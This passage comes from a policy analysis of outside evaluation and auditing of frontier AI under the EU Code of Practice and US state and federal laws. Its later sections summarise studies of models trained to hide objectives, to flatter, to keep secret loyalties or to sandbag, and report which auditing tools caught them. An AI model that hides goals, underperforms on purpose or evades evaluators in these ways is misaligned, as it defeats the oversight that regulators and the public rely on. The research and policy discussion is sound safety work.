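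The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Industry groups objected to both. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents technology companies, complained that the second draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment after EU lawmakers had explicitly rejected it.

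Several companies also lobbied the German government and parliament. The entries *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025) and *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) in the Bundestag's lobby register list the papers Microsoft and Google sent and who received them.

On 10 February 2025, Microsoft sent the economics ministry its *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Microsoft objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access after release, along with computing budgets and engineering support. It argued that developers usually gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other methods, such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

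A week later, Google sent the finance ministry its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Google argued that mandatory third-party assessment contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. On the same day it sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, in which it also complained about compulsory outside assessments "at every development step".

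The most detailed proposal was the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by several model providers that Google sent to the digital ministry on 25 February. The companies wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if a developer lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself and could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. Both criteria came from the draft, but the companies asked for the words "both criteria", which suggests that the draft had required only one. They also wanted to count only "substantial" additional risk.

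Some of the pressure came from outside industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but thought the safeguards overall had become much weaker since the first draft. The Future of Life Institute's register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), shows that it lobbied for mandatory testing by qualified and independent third parties.

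In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), the think tank interface proposed a simpler rule that would require outside assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where the profit motive had undermined internal checks. They argued that the problem is worse for AI because testers have so much freedom to choose their methods. They also noted that EU law requires independent assessment of products such as syringes and boilers.

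The comparison with boilers is limited because AI evaluators mostly lack the established technical standards that boiler inspectors can rely on. Microsoft made a similar point in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the economics ministry on 8 April. It argued that the science of evaluation was immature, that there were few expert assessors, and that a mandate would use up limited resources without clear benefit. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed additional risks and the developer lacked internal expertise but could find a qualified assessor.

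Soder and Oueslati argued that a default duty would ease the shortage of evaluators by giving new organisations the confidence to enter the market, while the exemption would protect developers in the meantime. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and public money to help build the field. Their answer to the shortage is convincing, because a developer that can't find an evaluator doesn't have to use one. It does less to address the concern about quality, since a qualified evaluator may still produce a poor test if nobody agrees on what makes a test good.

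The final Code combines elements of these proposals. Its two exceptions correspond to two of Microsoft's three conditions. A developer can avoid outside evaluation if its model adds no material risk or if it can't find an evaluator. The Code drops the condition about internal expertise, which would have excused the largest developers almost automatically, since they can afford to hire experts in every relevant field. It also makes outside evaluation the default, so the developer has to justify leaving it out. The 20-day search period is close to the four weeks that interface proposed, but interface's proposal had no exemption for similarly safe models.

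Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, covered a report in which two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of using structural advantages in the drafting process to weaken the rules. On the day the final text came out, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the code still placed a disproportionate burden on developers. On outside evaluation, the record supports parts of both complaints. The final duty has exceptions that the first draft's passage lacked, but it is much stronger than the optional assessment the companies had requested.

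### Whether a code can require outsiders

Industry's main legal argument was that the AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation. Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe told Euronews (2025) that third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". He was right about the Act, since Article 55 doesn't require outsiders to take part in the evaluations.

The dispute centres on recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. It refers to testing a model "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Microsoft read this as explicitly allowing developers to choose between the two. On that reading, a code that requires outside testing removes a choice the Act gives them.

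"As appropriate" doesn't necessarily leave the choice to the developer, because the recital does not specify who decides. A code of practice could reasonably define when outside testing is appropriate, for example when a model may add risk and a qualified evaluator is available. Samwald and colleagues list recital 114 among the legal foundations for the Code's commitment on risk analysis, so both sides rely on the same sentence. The recital's "or" does give the companies some support, because the Code requires both internal and external testing.

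The companies' reliance on a recital is also a little awkward, because in the joint paper they objected to turning "non-binding recitals" into commitments. Microsoft likewise warned, in its paper on the second draft, against confusing recitals with enforceable obligations. The two positions can be consistent, since using a recital to interpret an article is different from using it to create a duty. But a recital's non-binding status also makes it a weak basis for a right to refuse outside evaluators.

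CCIA Europe's point about the Act's history has similar limits. If lawmakers rejected a mandatory duty, the AI Office shouldn't read one into Article 55, but that doesn't mean a voluntary code can't include one, since a developer can decline to sign, as Meta did.

The companies could reply that the Code is less voluntary than it looks, because non-signatories can expect extra requests for information. The Decoder also noted that the Commission can give a code general validity across the EU, and suggested that this would give the outside tests the force of law. The legal objection would then be much stronger, because developers could no longer avoid the duty by refusing to sign. As long as the Code remains voluntary, the better view is that it can require outside evaluators even though the Act doesn't. If a developer hasn't signed, the AI Office would have to argue that internal testing was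 inadequate for that particular model.

### How easy it is to avoid outside evaluation

The exception for similarly safe models should rarely cover a leading developer's new flagship model. Companies usually release a flagship because it can do more than the last one, and greater general ability tends to bring higher scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that the new model was no more capable than its predecessor in any relevant respect. The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* accurately describes the code as requiring external evaluations of "some" models.

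Smaller models and routine updates can avoid outside evaluation much more easily. That is sensible for a single update with no new capabilities, but less so for a long series of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives similarly safe models their own heading in its template for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), so it evidently expects the exception to be a normal part of risk assessment. Whether the exception stays narrow depends largely on whether the AI Office adopts the stricter reading of Appendix 2.1, under which a developer can't use one exempt model to justify exempting the next.

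The exception for failed searches is easier to abuse. The developer decides what terms to offer evaluators, when to start searching and how large a safety margin to use if the search fails. The AI Office could limit abuse by asking to see the call for evaluators, the fee offered and the evaluators' reasons for declining. Without such checks, a developer could release a flagship model with no outside evaluation even though willing evaluators existed.

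The public would have difficulty noticing that a developer had used an exception, because the justification is in the Model Report, which only the AI Office routinely sees. The developer may still choose to disclose it.

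## Model tests, compliance audits and disclosure: what different rules ask of outsiders

The EU duty to use external evaluators concerns the model itself, because outsiders have to test it. American rules that bring in outsiders mostly require something else, although lawyers and politicians use words like "audit", "assessment" and "verification" for all of it. A rule can make three different demands:

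- **Model testing.** Outsiders run their own evaluations. In the pathogen example, they would ask the model about laboratory steps and judge how much its answers help.
- **Compliance audit.** Outsiders check whether the developer did what a law or its own framework requires. They would look for records that the developer ran the biology test it had promised and that the right executive approved the result.
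- **Disclosure.** The developer tells the public or a regulator how far outsiders took part. It can comply by reporting that none did.

California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure, and Illinois will also require a compliance audit from 2028. None of the three requires outsiders to test a model.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, shows how similar the two laws are. Both cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

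These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. Latham & Watkins call this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators were involved.

The two laws make more information public than the Code, which sends most of it only to the AI Office. A customer or journalist can compare what developers disclose, and a developer that used no outsiders has to say so. But a single vague sentence about outside involvement may be enough to comply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed the reports that developers were publishing by the end of 2025 and found that some didn't name their outside evaluators and many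 left out the methods. Readers of such a report can't judge the quality of the testing.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026. It copies much of the Californian and New York laws and adds a yearly audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies the developer's compliance, not the safety of its models.

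From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, covers the developer's framework, its reports on new models and its summaries of risks from internal use, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because Section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, the auditor must also check whether the developer has kept its own promises.

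The audit's required scope does not include Section 15, which requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor could therefore review how the framework deals with incidents without checking whether the developer reported them on time. Some summaries make the audit sound broader, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

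The Act sets several conditions for the auditor and its work:

- **Competence.** The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. An accounting firm that has hired such experts for earlier projects could qualify without having any on its permanent staff.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.
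- **Access.** The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The clause does not mention access to the model.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also disclose the methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

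The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it has empowered the senior staff responsible. This part of the audit comes closest to challenging the developer's safety claims. Even if the developer has kept every promise in its framework, an auditor could use this assessment to report that the executive in charge of safety has no power to delay a launch.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Every large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity from a critical audit could easily cost more, so it matters who gets to read the report.

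### Who sees the audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

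State officials can ask to see the report, but the Act gives them access "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy, and the enrolled text supports that reading.

Other clauses suggest that legislators expected officials to have the full audit report at least sometimes. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, and it requires developers to keep the full report for as long as they deploy a model, plus five years. The Attorney General could presumably demand the report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in a passage the developer has redacted.

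### The federal proposals

Two related proposals in the US Congress would have outsiders do more than check compliance. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's Section 112, under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, and the Center's director could call for extra audits.

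These verifiers would check compliance with the law, assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate for achieving "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks", and report to the director. This adequacy review is a fourth kind of demand, because the verifiers would judge whether the developer's rules are good enough, whereas a compliance auditor takes those rules as given.

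The value of verification depends on what counts as acceptable. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation among the terms the draft defines, so verifiers would at least start from a legal standard. They would still have to decide how that standard applies to a particular model, for instance how much help with a pathogen is too much.

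Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It keeps the licensed verifiers but, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, requires only "very large" developers to undergo their assessments. Daniel King writes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the verifier assesses whether the developer has a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly.

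Fathom, an organisation that campaigned for independent verification and supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science develops, because the bill sets one public standard but leaves the testing method open. OpenAI has also endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But competition could also make verifiers more lenient if developers pick the ones that object least. The government's power to revoke a verifier's licence is meant to prevent this, though officials would have to notice the leniency first.

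Neither proposal has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

The bill would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers in areas including auditing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft had a three-year restriction on state rules. If Congress passed the bill in time, the Illinois audit might never begin. The Illinois Act does let a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, provided that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

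### What companies promise

Developers' own safety frameworks also mention outsiders. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

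The clauses on outside review left the companies a lot of room. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues studied:

- G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, would ask outside experts for advice on its capability and safeguard assessments "as deemed appropriate".
- OpenAI would have third parties evaluate its safeguards if it considered this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available".
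- Meta would involve outside experts in risk management "where relevant".
- Google DeepMind treated outside input on its safeguards as optional and advisory.

Two companies made firmer promises, both about compliance. G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

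The scores measure what a company has put in writing, and a company may do more than it promises. The benchmark is also demanding, and some of the same researchers helped develop it. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks.

Qualified wording in a framework limits what a legally required audit can find. If a framework uses G42's wording, under which the company consults outsiders as it deems appropriate, the company can decide not to consult any about a risky model and still comply. The auditor would then have no breach to report.

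### A weak framework that the developer follows perfectly

Suppose a developer's framework promises one biology test of 100 textbook questions before each release and treats any score below 95% as acceptable. The model scores 90%, the responsible executive signs the form, and the developer publishes every document on time. The framework is still flawed, because the test is too easy to show whether the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, and the limit is so high that almost any model would pass.

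The disclosure laws do not require anyone outside the developer to review the framework. A virologist might read it on the developer's website and complain, but the developer has no duty to answer.

The Illinois auditor would most likely report that the developer had substantially complied. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds, and this framework does. The auditor must recommend improvements for "ensuring compliance" if a developer has deviated from the section, but this developer has complied.

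The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to object. If the developer claimed publicly that its model could not help anyone make a pathogen, an auditor with the right expertise could argue that 100 textbook questions don't support the claim. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the auditor would have to show that relying on those questions was unreasonable. A firm that the developer has hired to check records may be reluctant to argue this.

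An external evaluator under the EU Code would find the weak test much more easily than the high limit. It would ask the model harder questions and might show that the model can guide a beginner. The high limit is less clearly the evaluator's business, because the evaluator measures the model and the developer sets the tiers. The evaluator can still describe the danger it found, and the AI Office can question the tiers when it reads the Model Report.

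A licensed verifier under the federal draft would have the clearest duty to object to both faults, because it would have to judge whether the framework is adequate. A verifier that worked only from documents might still underestimate a model's abilities if nobody had measured them properly.

The answers change if the developer has an excellent framework but ignores it. For example, it might promise to get a safety committee's approval for every release, then launch a model without asking the committee. An external evaluator who tests only the model may never find out, but a compliance auditor who asks for the committee's minutes should find out quickly.

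| Reviewer | Test too easy | Limit too high | Good framework ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside reviewer (California, New York) | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| Compliance auditor (Illinois) | Unlikely to object | Unlikely to object | Objects |
| External evaluator (EU Code) | Objects | May object | Objects only if the test results reveal it |
| Licensed verifier (federal draft) | Objects | Objects, if the legal standard is strict enough | Objects |

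Model tests and compliance audits therefore cover different failures, and a developer that undergoes only one of them can still have serious failures that no outsider notices. A weak framework is the harder case for outsiders trying to test the substance of a safety claim, because the developer's paperwork gives no sign of a problem.

### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the fullest proposal for combining these reviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information.

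Under the proposal, auditors would assess the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still be wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a developer's main product may have good safeguards while a version customised for one client has few. A developer may change what the model can do by switching on a new tool the week after an evaluation. Or the public product may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. These are reasons not to rely on compliance audits of a single framework or on the model tests that the EU Code requires.

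Because audits can vary widely in depth, the proposal sorts them into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Each level specifies how much an auditor sees and which kinds of error the audit could still miss.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents |
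| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; internal safety records; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
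| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The auditor's conclusions depend heavily on the level. After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-4, the auditor no longer assumes this, and the approach draws on arms control, where each side has to plan for the other to cheat.

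Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count a few recent outside reviews of companies' risk reports as the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment and that the two higher levels might follow in 2027, though they were very unsure about this. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. These sums are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.2% of that revenue, and $1 million is also the maximum first penalty in Illinois.

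The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Its auditor examines internal controls and may read confidential records, which resembles the organisational side of AAL-2. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any models, and even AAL-1 includes model testing.

An auditor working to this proposal would object to the textbook quiz, because auditors choose their own tests and measures instead of validating the company's choices. The auditor could also object to the 95% limit by comparing it with industry best practice, but the developer could more easily dispute that objection as a personal opinion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written sufficiently detailed criteria that everyone accepts, and that existing regulations contain few substantive standards for auditors to apply.

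One solution they mention is for governments to set a limit on risk and for private bodies to work out how developers can stay below it. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. They also want an independent body to inspect the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Congress created a similar body for company audits after the Enron scandal.

The paper has 48 authors, and all except the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, may disagree with some of its claims. Some work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR and UL Solutions, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That is a reason to check the paper's cost estimates, but it doesn't weaken the argument about levels, which is explicit about what the cheaper audits cannot find.

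### Compliance audits as a first step

There is a reasonable case for starting with a much more modest audit, as Illinois did, mainly because the auditor knows what to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Two competent teams might disagree for months about whether a biology test is realistic, but they should agree much sooner on whether a company ran the test it had promised.

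A compliance audit also helps hold a company to its promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. An auditor who returns every year can document whether the company kept its remaining commitments. Illinois also requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework.

The audits could also make deeper reviews easier to arrange. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start working out how auditors will get access to confidential material, and to build on their existing procedures for outside security testing. Once a company has contracts and secure rooms for auditors, it has fewer practical reasons to turn away evaluators who want to test its models.

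The most serious objection to compliance audits is that they reward vague frameworks. A developer that promises an uplift study with 200 participants can be fined for stopping at 150, while one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" runs almost no risk of a fine. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less, and the audit could weaken the frameworks it was meant to enforce. Public criticism of weak frameworks and the wish to impress customers encourage developers to promise more, but without the threat of a fine.

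Audits may also reassure people too much. Brundage and colleagues point to an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud while auditors see their task as much narrower. Someone who reads that an AI company has passed an independent safety audit will probably assume an outsider found its models safe.

On balance, a compliance audit is worth having if legislators treat it as incomplete. Developers would have much less incentive to be vague if the law set minimum content for their frameworks, such as measurable risk limits and a named test for each risk. Even without a new law, auditors could report which commitments were too vague to check. The Illinois Act does not prevent this, and a published list of such commitments would embarrass a developer more than a finding of substantial compliance.

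From 1 January 2029, the Act also requires the state's emergency management agency to send legislators and the governor a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. The first audits should be complete by then, and the agency could use them to judge whether the frameworks are strong enough to be worth auditing. It will have to rely on the redacted copies unless developers choose to show it more.

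## Access, information and time

An external evaluator under the EU Code has to test a developer's model, usually before its release, whereas an Illinois auditor can do most of the job by reading documents. The developer decides which version to hand over, what to explain about it and when the testing must stop. If the access, information or time is inadequate, even a skilled and independent evaluator may find very little.

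### What the Code promises evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers every team that tests a model, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to outsiders. Samwald and colleagues list four things that the developer must provide:

- **Access to the model.** "As appropriate", this includes the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning), its logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next word), its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how its output would shift if its parameters changed slightly). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests.
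- **Information.** Evaluators should get the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The specifications include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model.
- **Time.** Evaluators need long enough to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.
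- **Resources.** The developer must ensure adequate staffing, though it may take an outside evaluator's word for this. It must also provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

In the pathogen example, an evaluator with only the public version might record 40 refusals in 50 questions and learn almost nothing about the model's knowledge of pathogens. The helpful-only version would answer the questions. The training data would show whether the developer had removed papers on certain pathogens, so the evaluator could check whether the model had learned about those pathogens anyway. Past results would show which questions the developer had never asked.

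The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave the developer less discretion than they seem to. Outsiders' tests must draw out at least as much of the model's capabilities as a realistic wrongdoer could, and the Code names fine-tuning, or training the model further, as one way to do this. If a wrongdoer could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who can't has not had adequate access, regardless of the contract's terms. The AI Office, which can now obtain access to models itself, can insist on this reading.

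The Code bans companies from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission. Company practice in 2025 came close to this standard but did not always meet it. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison, Anthropic gave evaluators connections that stored no content, and Google DeepMind and xAI reported keeping no record of inputs or outputs. OpenAI offered the same protection on request, if technically feasible, but under the Code evaluators shouldn't have to request it. Brundage and colleagues report, however, that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data.

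### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define the Code's vague terms precisely. They propose three access levels, each adding to the one before. The middle level, "grey-box" access, gives a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to alter the model.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
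|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, chains of thought, earlier versions, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, probabilities of each output, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and data | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
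| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

At AL1, an evaluator in the pathogen example could find that the helpful-only model answers most of the laboratory questions, or that simple rewording gets past the filter. Charnock and colleagues expect such tests to reveal only obvious problems. At AL2, the evaluator could train the model on a few sample answers and see whether it then gives correct answers that no prompt had produced. At AL3, the evaluator could examine the model's internal workings for signs that it was performing below its ability. The full transcripts would also show whether the developer's own low score was due to the model's limited ability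 or a poorly designed test.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for an even larger jump or a release that depends on the evaluation results. They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and think companies could easily offer AL2 today.

Charnock and colleagues' minimum looks too generous to developers. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it should be the usual starting point for a new flagship model. Minor updates, which they give as an example for AL1, will often be exempt from outside evaluation because they are similarly safe. That leaves few models for which AL1 would be enough. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following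 best practice, or even the state of the art, may not satisfy the Code.

The levels also depend on what companies already do. AL2 counts as the state of the art partly because OpenAI and others have at some point let outsiders fine-tune models or see output probabilities. White-box access counts as "more innovative" because no outside evaluator has yet tried it on a closed model, although the Code lists activations and gradients by name. If current practice sets the standard, developers as a group have a reason to limit the access they give.

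### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues did this with four teams. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the design. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained the language model not to reveal this objective. The teams did not know what they were looking for. They could test the model's behaviour, examine its internals or search its training data, depending on their access.

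Three of the four teams found the objective. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. Only one team was in that position, so its failure could be due to its skill or luck rather than poor access. But the result suggests that information about a model can matter as much as access to its internals. This is a problem for real evaluations, because Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely or never receive training data.

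A larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that deeper access always helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

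| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Black-box tools did best. Tools that used the models' internals helped on some models, mainly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from examples.

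This result is weaker evidence against white-box access than it looks, because the investigator often underused some of its tools, had trouble separating useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. A human specialist with several weeks might do better. The experiment also did not test access to training data, which had mattered most to the human teams.

The results also show that black-box access can vary a lot. The best tools fed the model plain text outside the usual chat format or wrote the start of its reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The Code does not name this kind of control. A developer could offer chains of thought and a helpful-only version of the model and still block the methods that worked best.

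*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a fault more directly relevant to tests of dangerous capabilities. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged by underperforming on certain tests and three were honest but had quirks meant to confuse investigators. Another team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and misclassifying all three honest ones as sandbagging.

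The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, but classified only two of the five correctly. Training was more useful for recovering hidden performance. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator in the pathogen example, who mainly needs to know how much help the model can give rather than why it gave less before.

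The researchers made the sandbagging models deliberately, and these may be easier or harder to expose than ones that arise by accident. The study also had few models and only one team of investigators. Even so, the finding supports making fine-tuning a normal part of outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning only from AL2 upward.

### What evaluators have received

METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and its *Evaluation reports* lists the work as a partnership with the developer. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores, so the scores were closer to a minimum for what the models could do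 than to the maximum that a safety decision needs.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers several models from later in 2025, and much of it comes from companies' survey answers. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Model | Outside evaluators | Deepest access that any of them had | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions, with no stored content | A week or less |
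| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine groups, including METR, SecureBio and the US and UK government institutes | Helpful-only or base model, filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Not named | Black-box, filters off | Three to five weeks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |

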